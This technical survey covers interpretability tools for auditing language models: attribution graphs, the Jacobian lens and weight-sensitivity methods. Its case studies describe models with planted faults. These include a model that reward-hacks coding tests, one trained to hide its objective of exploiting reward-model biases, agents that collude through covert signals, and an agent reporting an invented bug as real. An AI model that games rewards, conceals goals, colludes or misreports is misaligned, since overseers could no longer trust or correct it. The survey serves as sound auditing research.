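In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. To find the latents responsible, Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much their average activation on 44 prompts rose after this kind of fine-tuning. They then tested the top latents by steering, adding each one's direction to the original model's activations to see if misalignment appeared and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations to see if misalignment went away. In each case they used the strongest steering that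 left no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

The latent with the most control over misalignment, labelled "toxic persona", ranked only tenth by change in activation. The latents whose activation changes most are evidently not always the ones that most affect behaviour. The method also requires two versions of the model, one with the fault and one without.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing need only the faulty model to compute their scores. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They steered each model with the 100 latents that had the largest attribution difference, and with the 100 that had the largest activation difference from a separate, sound model. GPT-5 graded the results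 for misalignment.

In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the faulty model away from the behaviour or the sound model towards it. The average effect was also larger. This is good evidence that attribution is the better way to choose candidates, although it comes from only two behaviours. The method requires examples of the behaviour, so it can help explain only faults that are already known.

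The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it also induced the fault more strongly than steering with any other latent in either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its closest vocabulary words include "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt". The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary replies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

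The two faults may share a mechanism. Alternatively, the bad completions may have been more dramatic in tone than the good ones, in which case the attribution difference would favour a latent for dramatic language whatever caused the fault. Pairs matched for tone would help separate these explanations. The figures of 53% and 40% don't help separate them, because they come from adding the latent to models without the fault, which shows only what the latent could cause. Suppressing latents in the faulty models comes closer to testing what caused the behaviour, and many latents in the attribution lists passed that test.

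### Attribution graphs, step by step

A ranked list does not show how latents affect each other. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) addressed this for GPT-2 Small by inserting sparse modules that made much of the computation linear. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a related method for much larger models. They call the learned units features instead of latents. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token.

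The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature tends to reappear in successive layers, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Training takes a lot of compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 9B.

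The researchers then adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold these constant. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as an error node. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what caused them.

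With attention and normalisation frozen, features affect each other's inputs linearly. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, the derivative of the second feature's input with respect to that activation. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.4 from a "state" feature and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is then exactly 1.7. One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

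Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They measure each node's influence on the output the way CAGE does for sentences, except that they take the absolute values of negative edges instead of setting them to zero. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

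Finally, researchers test the graph by inhibiting features in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained both a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

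Some of these checks are nearly certain to succeed. With attention frozen, inhibiting a feature changes the next one through the same fixed weights used to compute the edge between them, so the direct effect must roughly match the graph. Effects further along the route and on the output can differ from the graph. The change to "Sacramento" is therefore much stronger evidence than the drop in the "Texas" features.

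### How closely the replacement matches the original

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successful cases, and even these explain only a small part of the model's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for an 18-layer research model, run without error nodes or frozen attention, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt and the rest from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% came from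 the prompt.

Adding error nodes makes the outputs match, but the two models may still respond differently to the same change. The graphs did fairly well for nearby layers. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers changed an activation in both models, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of the changes eventually became badly wrong.

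The method can fail on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters, it refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" features are on by default and familiar names suppress them, so explaining an invented answer means explaining why those features were off. Lindsey and colleagues say that, because of such gaps, finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

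### Later improvements

The original graphs could not show why an attention head attended to a particular token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this completion to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, the attention score is a sum of products, one for each pair of query and key features, and the largest products show which features the head matched.

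In this example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze attention in the rest, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate.

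Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream, because errors accumulated when they also replaced the attention layers. The drawback is that the edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so these edges are again gradient estimates that may hold only close to the given prompt. ACC++, the method of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces the causes of attention from a single forward pass, without a replacement model.

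Anthropic released a library for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so outside researchers can now check the method themselves. On the Neuronpedia website, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describe replications by several teams. On Gemma 2 2B, they again found both the "Texas" step and the shortcut. Closer imitation of a model's outputs does not guarantee a better explanation. When they fine-tuned transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the share of influence that graphs could trace to the prompt did not increase.

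### What steering leaves open

Marks and colleagues planted a goal in a model by training it to exploit known biases in reward models, which score replies during training. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features related to these biases, and inhibiting them reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This steering result may be a misleading guide to ordinary audits, because the transcoder's training data included the invented documents that described the biases, which probably made the features easier to find.

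Another bias was towards adding chocolate to recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the route through these features in the graph was weak, and the strongest routes ran from ordinary recipe features. Training had apparently also given the model a direct tendency to suggest chocolate, which might remain if the hidden goal were removed. An auditor who relied on steering alone might miss this tendency and attribute the answer to the hidden goal.

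Steering does not confirm a label either. In the study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Steering with either kind of feature could make answers ending in 5 more likely. They discovered the mistake because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. An auditor can't check every case for a label like "deception" or "provocative", but can write down what the label predicts and test those predictions on new prompts, including some on which the feature should stay inactive.

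The list of features also depends on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to split concepts even more finely. If a behaviour depends on twenty narrow features, each may have too small an effect to stand out when an auditor steers with them one at a time. Barez and colleagues also note that SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different features.

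To test whether a list of features is complete, the auditor can suppress them all together and measure how often the behaviour remains. In the poem example, a quarter of the original probability remained. Stronger suppression might remove the rest, but it might also damage the model's ability to write poems, so the auditor should check that the model can still write ordinary ones. Any behaviour that remains may come from features missing from the list, from attention, or from the part of the activations that the dictionary could not reconstruct.

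## Averaged Jacobians, tested on models with planted objectives

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and someone then has to label what they learned. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which avoids both steps by using directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. It turns a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. The researchers tried it on two models with planted faults.

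### From one Jacobian to an average

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian of h_final,t′ with respect to h_ℓ,t gives the first-order effect of a small change in the activation. The J-lens averages these Jacobians and then applies the model's usual last steps:

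J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, with 8,256 pairs of positions per text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the Jacobian of the second-to-last layer instead, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

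Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes an activation's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. For example, when the task is to give the opposite of "small", the direction for "small" may make "big" more likely, which it would not do in most texts.

In the two-unit network, the gradients at (1, 1) and (2, 2) are (6, −3) and (11, 2), and their average is (8.5, −0.5). The average for x1 stays large because both of its derivatives are positive. The average for x2 is close to zero because its derivatives have opposite signs, even though the output responds to x2 at both points.

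Unlike SmoothGrad, which needs a new average for each input, the J-lens uses the same matrix for every prompt.

### How it differs from the logit lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation. This is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, and it works only if the middle layer and the final layer use the same direction to represent a word.

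Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), later layers add the first entry to the second, and the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the second entry. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens first converts (1, 0) to (1, 1), so it gives "spider" a score of 1.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly so on two. The tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's output, did worse than both because it tended to give the final answer too early.

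A word can appear in the readout without affecting the answer, so the researchers also swapped words inside the model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider". When they exchanged the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

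### The cost of a lens

Estimating the matrices takes one backward pass per text for each entry of the residual stream. Each pass covers all layers and source positions at once. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, 1,000 texts would take 8.2 million backward passes, or about 100 hours on the hardware assumed earlier. But Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens built from only 10 texts did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. Processing 10 texts would take about an hour.

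Applying the lens takes much less computation. For one layer of the example model, multiplying by J_ℓ and the unembedding adds about 1% to the computation of a forward pass. Reading all 80 layers at every token would roughly double that computation, so an auditor might read only a few layers, or only the tokens where the model makes a decision.

### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that did this, and it then misbehaved in ways they had not trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

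Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from this work. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the top ten in the middle layers at the start of the reply.

| Checkpoint | Latest training | Deception words in the readout |
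|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Almost none |
| After documents | Synthetic documents describing reward hacks | Many |
| After coding | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Most |
| After safety training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Fewer, but still present |

The counts were highest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the activation at that token. They were lower on average over the first 20 tokens the model generated itself. In one example, the user asked for code to check credit card numbers. At "I", the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

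This result is harder to interpret because the readouts of the checkpoint trained only on documents already contained many deception words. The documents described reward hacks, but the checkpoint had not yet gone through the coding training in which the model learned to use them. The deception words may therefore partly reflect the subject of the documents. A useful control would be a model that remains honest after training on documents about the same hacks. Without that control, the test shows that the J-lens can distinguish models with this training history from one without it, but not that it detects an intention to deceive.

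None of the checkpoints gave a signal on prompts unrelated to coding, which is consistent with a fault specific to coding. An auditor who tried only general questions would have found nothing.

### A model that hides its objective

The other test used the model from the previous section that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models' biases. They had also trained it to conceal this aim from users. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the middle layers at the start of each reply. They used three categories of prompt:

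- Neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?"
- Prompts that touch on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, where the chocolate bias applies.
- Questions about the model, such as "Tell me about yourself."

The words appeared consistently in all three categories, most often on prompts related to a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt for a baseline model trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the faulty model.

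The result on neutral prompts is the most useful for auditing, because the auditor would not need to guess which subjects trigger the fault. But the researchers already knew the model's hidden objective when they looked for these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have to read up to about 350 words per prompt, 25 at each of about 14 sampled layers. Most of the top words were ordinary, such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and an auditor who noticed "bias" might take it for a concern about prejudice.

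A fairer test would mix the lists with lists from sound models and give them all to people who did not know the fault. A developer could also compare a model's readouts with those of an earlier checkpoint and look for words that have become more common. This requires no list of suspicious words, but a change could have a harmless cause.

### Removing what training added

In both tests, the researchers read the activations but did not remove the suspicious words' directions to see whether the model behaved better. They did run a removal experiment on a different planted disposition, towards honesty.

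Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, but its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks was not trained. It was then given 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and was asked to write a progress report for each. A language model scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the bug as real.

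Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly", "truth" and "ethical" also became more common in the readouts. When the researchers removed the directions of 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that most of the improvement depended on those directions.

Results were less clear on 100 role-play scenarios in which the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 words raised it to 0.23. The same removal raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the training.

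### Which directions averaging favours

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show this for four open models and then derive what the average retains. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓ v‖ = magnitude × agreement across positions × agreement across contexts

Magnitude is the average size of the direction's effect on the final residual stream. The two agreement factors lie between 0 and 1 and are low when effects on different later tokens, or in different texts, point in different directions and cancel.

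The two-unit network has no token positions, so only magnitude and agreement across contexts apply. At (1, 1) and (2, 2), the effects of x1 are 6 and 11, which gives a magnitude of 8.5 and an agreement of 1. The effects of x2 are −3 and 2. Their average size is 2.5 and their signed average is −0.5, so the agreement is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

Averaging therefore favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, persist over many tokens and are similar in most texts. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something with a steady effect across tokens, and word type as something whose effect changes quickly. They also propose a family of lenses that give later positions different weights, to pick up effects that alternate from token to token.

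For an auditor, the agreement across contexts matters most. Suppose a secret trigger occurs in one of the 1,000 texts, and a direction changes some output by 10 units after the trigger but has no effect otherwise. The direction's average effect is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that changes the output by 1 unit in every text. If the trigger occurs in none of the texts, the average effect is zero. The J-lens could still reveal such a fault if the model also represented it with common words such as "fake" or "reward", as the models in both tests apparently did.

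The formula does not include how much of an activation lies along a direction, so a direction can rank highly in the J-lens while explaining little of the variance in the activations. This fits a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that approximating activations as sums of a few J-lens directions, typically up to 25, explains at most 10% of the variance.

#### The averaged Jacobian as a predictor

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the J-lens differently in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian is the slope of the least-squares linear prediction of the model's average future state.

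Whether a function's average derivative equals the slope of its best-fitting line can depend on the distribution of its inputs. For f(h) = h³, both are 3 if h follows a standard Gaussian distribution. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line has slope 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

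Yan and colleagues acknowledge this source of error. They measured the mismatch on the open model Qwen3-8B and found that it grew with distance from the final layer. This may explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a network. Gurnee and colleagues leave open another possibility, that early layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some are pairs of neighbouring positions, which mainly concern the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of places where it detected the intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, the average was 16.5. Filtering did not help on multi-step questions.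 The researchers describe the work as still in progress.

### What a readout can miss

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, so a concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. "Blackmail", for instance, appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging the activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. The resulting "template lens" can find longer words, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

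The readout also does not show how its words relate to each other. "Fake" could refer to the model's own code, a claim by the user or a fictional scene. At some positions, the researchers could not make sense of the top words.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the behaviour under study. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the activations, for example "Spanish" for "French". "Spanish" had appeared in the readout both when the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language and when it was asked to continue the passage. The swap changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. An auditor who finds "fraud" in a readout should therefore remove or swap it before concluding that it influenced the reply.

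The readout can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, evidently using their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic with enough training and no longer appear in the readout. Finding no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

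### Tests on open-weight models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and Neuronpedia hosts lenses for open models. Yan and colleagues built their own lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 texts and recovered intermediate concepts on the same six kinds of prompt. They compared versions of the J-lens only with each other, so they did not test its advantage over the logit lens.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used released lenses on four open models to look for collusion, in which some agents secretly work together against the assigned task. On the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they read each agent's activations just before it replied. Words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also for 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Words about remorse best distinguished the two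 conditions, appearing for 51 agents when they were colluding and 3 when they had honest instructions.

These agents colluded because their prompts told them to, so the study does not repeat the tests on planted objectives. The words in the readout may also partly reflect the prompts, because Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in a prompt was often enough to make it appear there.

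The causal evidence is stronger. In a card-counting task, one agent used casual remarks to signal to another whether the count was negative, neutral or "hot". Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the "HOT" and "Negative" directions in the receiving agent. An exact exchange raised the share of negative hands that the agent read as hot from 2% to 30%, and a swap at 1.25 times that strength raised it to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

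The study also shows that a fixed word list can be unreliable. The researchers scored runs by how strongly collusion-related words appeared, then measured how often a colluding run scored higher than an honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the word list gave 0.984 for Llama 3.3 70B but 0.395 for GPT-OSS-20B.

They therefore developed a method that needs no word list and looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. It averaged 0.921 over the four models, compared with 0.745 for the word list and 0.993 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. When honest agents had different jobs, its score fell to 0.519, little better than guessing, because agents with related jobs also share concepts that the others lack.

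## Sensitivity to the weights, checked by changing them

The methods so far treat a model's weights as fixed, but developers often change them after an audit. They may quantise the weights, delete some (pruning) or fine-tune the model. Derivatives with respect to the weights suggest which weights a behaviour depends on and how much changes like these might affect that behaviour. An auditor can check both by changing the weights in a copy of the model and running it.

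### Scoring a weight

To estimate how much a weight w contributes to a metric f, the auditor can ask what would happen if w were zero. Going from w to zero is a step of −w, so the first-order approximation gives

f(with w set to zero) − f ≈ −w × ∂f/∂w

A weight's score is w × ∂f/∂w, the same formula as gradient times input, with the weight in place of the input. One backward pass scores every weight, although the gradients for 70 billion weights take 280 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

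In the two-unit network at (1, 1), the weight from h1 to y is 3 and its gradient is 1, so its score is 3. Deleting it lowers y from 3 to 0. The weights of h2, which is inactive at this input, all score zero, but deleting them would lower y from 11 to 6 at (2, 2). An auditor should therefore compute the scores on inputs that produce the behaviour being audited.

Scores can also be misleading when several weights change together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies pruning scores to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It shows that, to first order, the predictions for single weights add up, which leaves out interactions between the weights. At (2, 2), the two weights from the inputs into h2 score 10 each, so the predicted fall in y from deleting both is 20. But deleting either one switches h2 off and lowers y by 5, and deleting both has the same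 effect. Underestimates are more dangerous. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier reports that removing units with small first-order scores, especially in deeper layers, can still raise the loss noticeably.

Some researchers define importance without gradients. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of components. It counts components as unimportant for an input only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. In the earlier saturation example, min(1, a + b), a and b cannot both count as unimportant, because removing them together changes the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this approach to a language model and adds adversarial ablations, which are removals chosen to do the most damage.

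### The same function with different gradients

Many tools rank parts of a network by gradient size alone, but that size depends on how the network expresses its function. Suppose we multiply the weights into h1 by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10. The value of h1 becomes ten times larger, but its contribution to y stays the same for every input. At (1, 1), the weights and gradients change as follows.

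| Weight | Value before | Gradient before | Value after | Gradient after | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| x1 into h1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| x2 into h1 | −1 | 3 | −10 | 0.3 | −3 |

Ranked by gradient, the outgoing weight moves from last place to first, while its product with the gradient stays at 3.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) explains that a transformer's weights can be changed in many ways without affecting its output. These changes are called reparameterisations. An attention head's scores depend only on products of queries and keys, so multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the output the same. The same holds for a head's value and output weights, and for two of the three matrices in SwiGLU, the MLP block of Llama-style models. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, stores the change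 to a weight matrix as a product BA of two narrow matrices. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A gives the same product for any invertible matrix G.

Kim proves that rescaling each head separately can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size, as long as their gradients are not zero. To test how this affects practical decisions, Kim rescaled trained models, confirmed that their predictions were essentially unchanged, and repeated each decision. The tests covered pruning, choosing which components of a LoRA update to discard, and clipping, a step in privacy-preserving training that shrinks an example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold.

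| Decision based on gradient size | Tests | Agreement before and after rescaling (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Three most important heads in a layer | 66, on text classifiers | One head in three |
| Which examples to clip | The same 66 | 20.8% of decisions reversed |
| Which 15% of all heads to prune | 14, on text classifiers | 52% of the heads on either list were on both |
| Which 25% of LoRA components to discard | 6 LoRA updates on two classifiers | 40% and 46%, measured the same way |

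In the most extreme pruning test, the two lists of 22 heads differed in only four places. Pruning the list from the original weights left a sentiment classifier with 50.9% accuracy, close to guessing, while pruning the other left it with 94.8%. An auditor therefore can't assume that the scaling a model is released with is the right one for measuring importance. For LoRA, the choice of which components to discard hardly affected accuracy, with a median difference of 0.34 percentage points for one classifier and zero for the other.

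These tests used deliberately large scale factors, from 0.125 to 10. Factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would have balanced the paired matrices in the eight public models Kim measured. With factors from 0.5 to 2, the average overlap in the top three heads of one classifier was 79%, compared with 51% for the larger range. Natural imbalances therefore probably do less harm than the table suggests. However, the milder factors still produced a 17.9-percentage-point difference in accuracy after pruning on one task, and some quantisation software rescales paired matrices on purpose. The study's language models, which had up to 1.1 billion parameters, showed similar disagreements.

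Kim tried multiplying the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, balancing the paired matrices before taking gradients, and removing each head and measuring the effect. These three alternatives gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Balancing is not enough for LoRA, where G can mix the components together, so Kim derives a score that depends only on the product BA. A stable ranking may still be poor, and Kim warns that pruning the heads chosen after balancing can also harm accuracy. Rescaling doesn't change gradients with respect to the model's inputs, because they depend only on the function the model computes.

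### Predicting the effect of a change

Let Δ be the list of changes to all the weights. The second-order estimate of the loss after the change is

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. In the two-unit network at (1, 1), we can use y in place of the loss and raise both the weight from x1 into h1 and the weight from h1 to y by 1. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the first-order estimate is a rise of 4. The true rise is 5, because h1 becomes 2 and its outgoing weight becomes 4. The Hessian entry for this pair of weights is 1 and appears twice in the sum, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which accounts for the difference. For a large model, a Hessian-vector product gives this term.

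Training pushes the gradient of the average loss towards zero, so most work on quantisation drops the first-order term. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) lists this among the field's standard assumptions, along with the assumption that changes in different layers don't interact. An auditor should keep the term when the metric isn't the average training loss, for example when it is the log-probability of a refusal on a particular prompt, because training may not have minimised that metric.

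The first-order term does vanish if the question is how far the model's output probabilities move, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model. As in the derivation of Fisher Scope, the leading term is then quadratic, whether or not the model is well trained. The second derivatives of the divergence at Δ = 0 form a matrix called the Fisher information:

F = average of ggᵀ

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ × average of (g·Δ)²

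Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of a text the model itself generated, and the average is over many such texts. The divergence is the average drop in log-probability, so its Hessian is minus the average Hessian of the log-probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, this equals the average of ggᵀ.

Suppose a model has one weight w and writes "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−w) and "no" otherwise. At w = 0 the probability of "yes" is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability, g, is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", so F, the average of g², is 0.25. If w moves by 0.4, the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.020, and the true value is also 0.020 after rounding. If w moves by 4, the prediction is 2.0 but the true value is 1.3.

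Researchers simplify further for large models. *G²PTQ* (2026) derives the Fisher matrix using labels sampled from the original model, as above. Many methods use existing text instead, which gives the "empirical Fisher". *Align, Then Correct* (2026) then replaces each layer's matrix with a product of two much smaller ones. Another common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which makes the estimate ½ × average of Σ g_i²Δ_i². This is accurate if the rounding errors of different weights have unrelated signs. But if 1,000 weights have equal gradients and equal errors of the same sign, the full estimate is 1,000 times the diagonal one.

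### Quantisation: predicted and measured

*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) tested the diagonal estimate on five language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Lu and Ni quantised each model in three formats and measured the divergence on continuations of 256 tokens. They wrote down most of their criteria before the runs.

The estimate worked well for comparing similar formats. On Qwen3-8B, Lu and Ni calibrated it on one version of 4-bit quantisation and predicted the divergence for three other versions to within 4%. Absolute predictions were less reliable, because a few texts contributed much of the average. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across three sets of texts. Lu and Ni therefore dropped the highest 5% of values from both averages, which gave these ratios for the other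 four models (1 is a perfect prediction):

| Model | 8-bit integer | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.09 |

The large errors had different causes. For OLMo-2, the 4-bit change was too big for a quadratic estimate, and applying only an eighth of it brought the ratio down to 1.05. For Qwen3-32B, the ratio was still 4.0 at a quarter of the change, so size was not the main problem. Lu and Ni traced the error to one matrix in the last layer. Quantising that matrix alone produced a divergence of 196 per text, compared with 27 for all the others together. Most of the excess came from two of its 25,600 input columns, whose rounding errors lined up with the gradient. Comparing the diagonal estimate with one that includes interactions within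 each matrix revealed the problem matrix, though its weights alone did not distinguish it from the others.

The 8-bit predictions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, got worse as the change to the weights got smaller. At a quarter of the 8-bit integer change, the measured divergence was 27 times the prediction. Small changes to the weights can send a token to a different expert, an effect that gradients miss. Lu and Ni treat this result as an observation because a control failed.

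Computing gradients in bfloat16 also caused errors. It made the estimate for one text more than 1,000 times too large, and a handful of such texts made the average prediction for Qwen3-8B about four times too high. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the lower half of the backward pass removed most of the error.

Lu and Ni then built a screening tool that includes interactions within each matrix and tried it on Mistral-7B, which they had not used before. The measured divergence was 3% to 12% above the prediction in all six configurations, although the diagonal estimate would also have met their criterion. The predictions took 8.0 minutes of GPU time and the exact measurements took 8.7. Prediction saves computation for a developer choosing among thousands of format combinations, but an auditor with one quantised model may as well measure the divergence directly.

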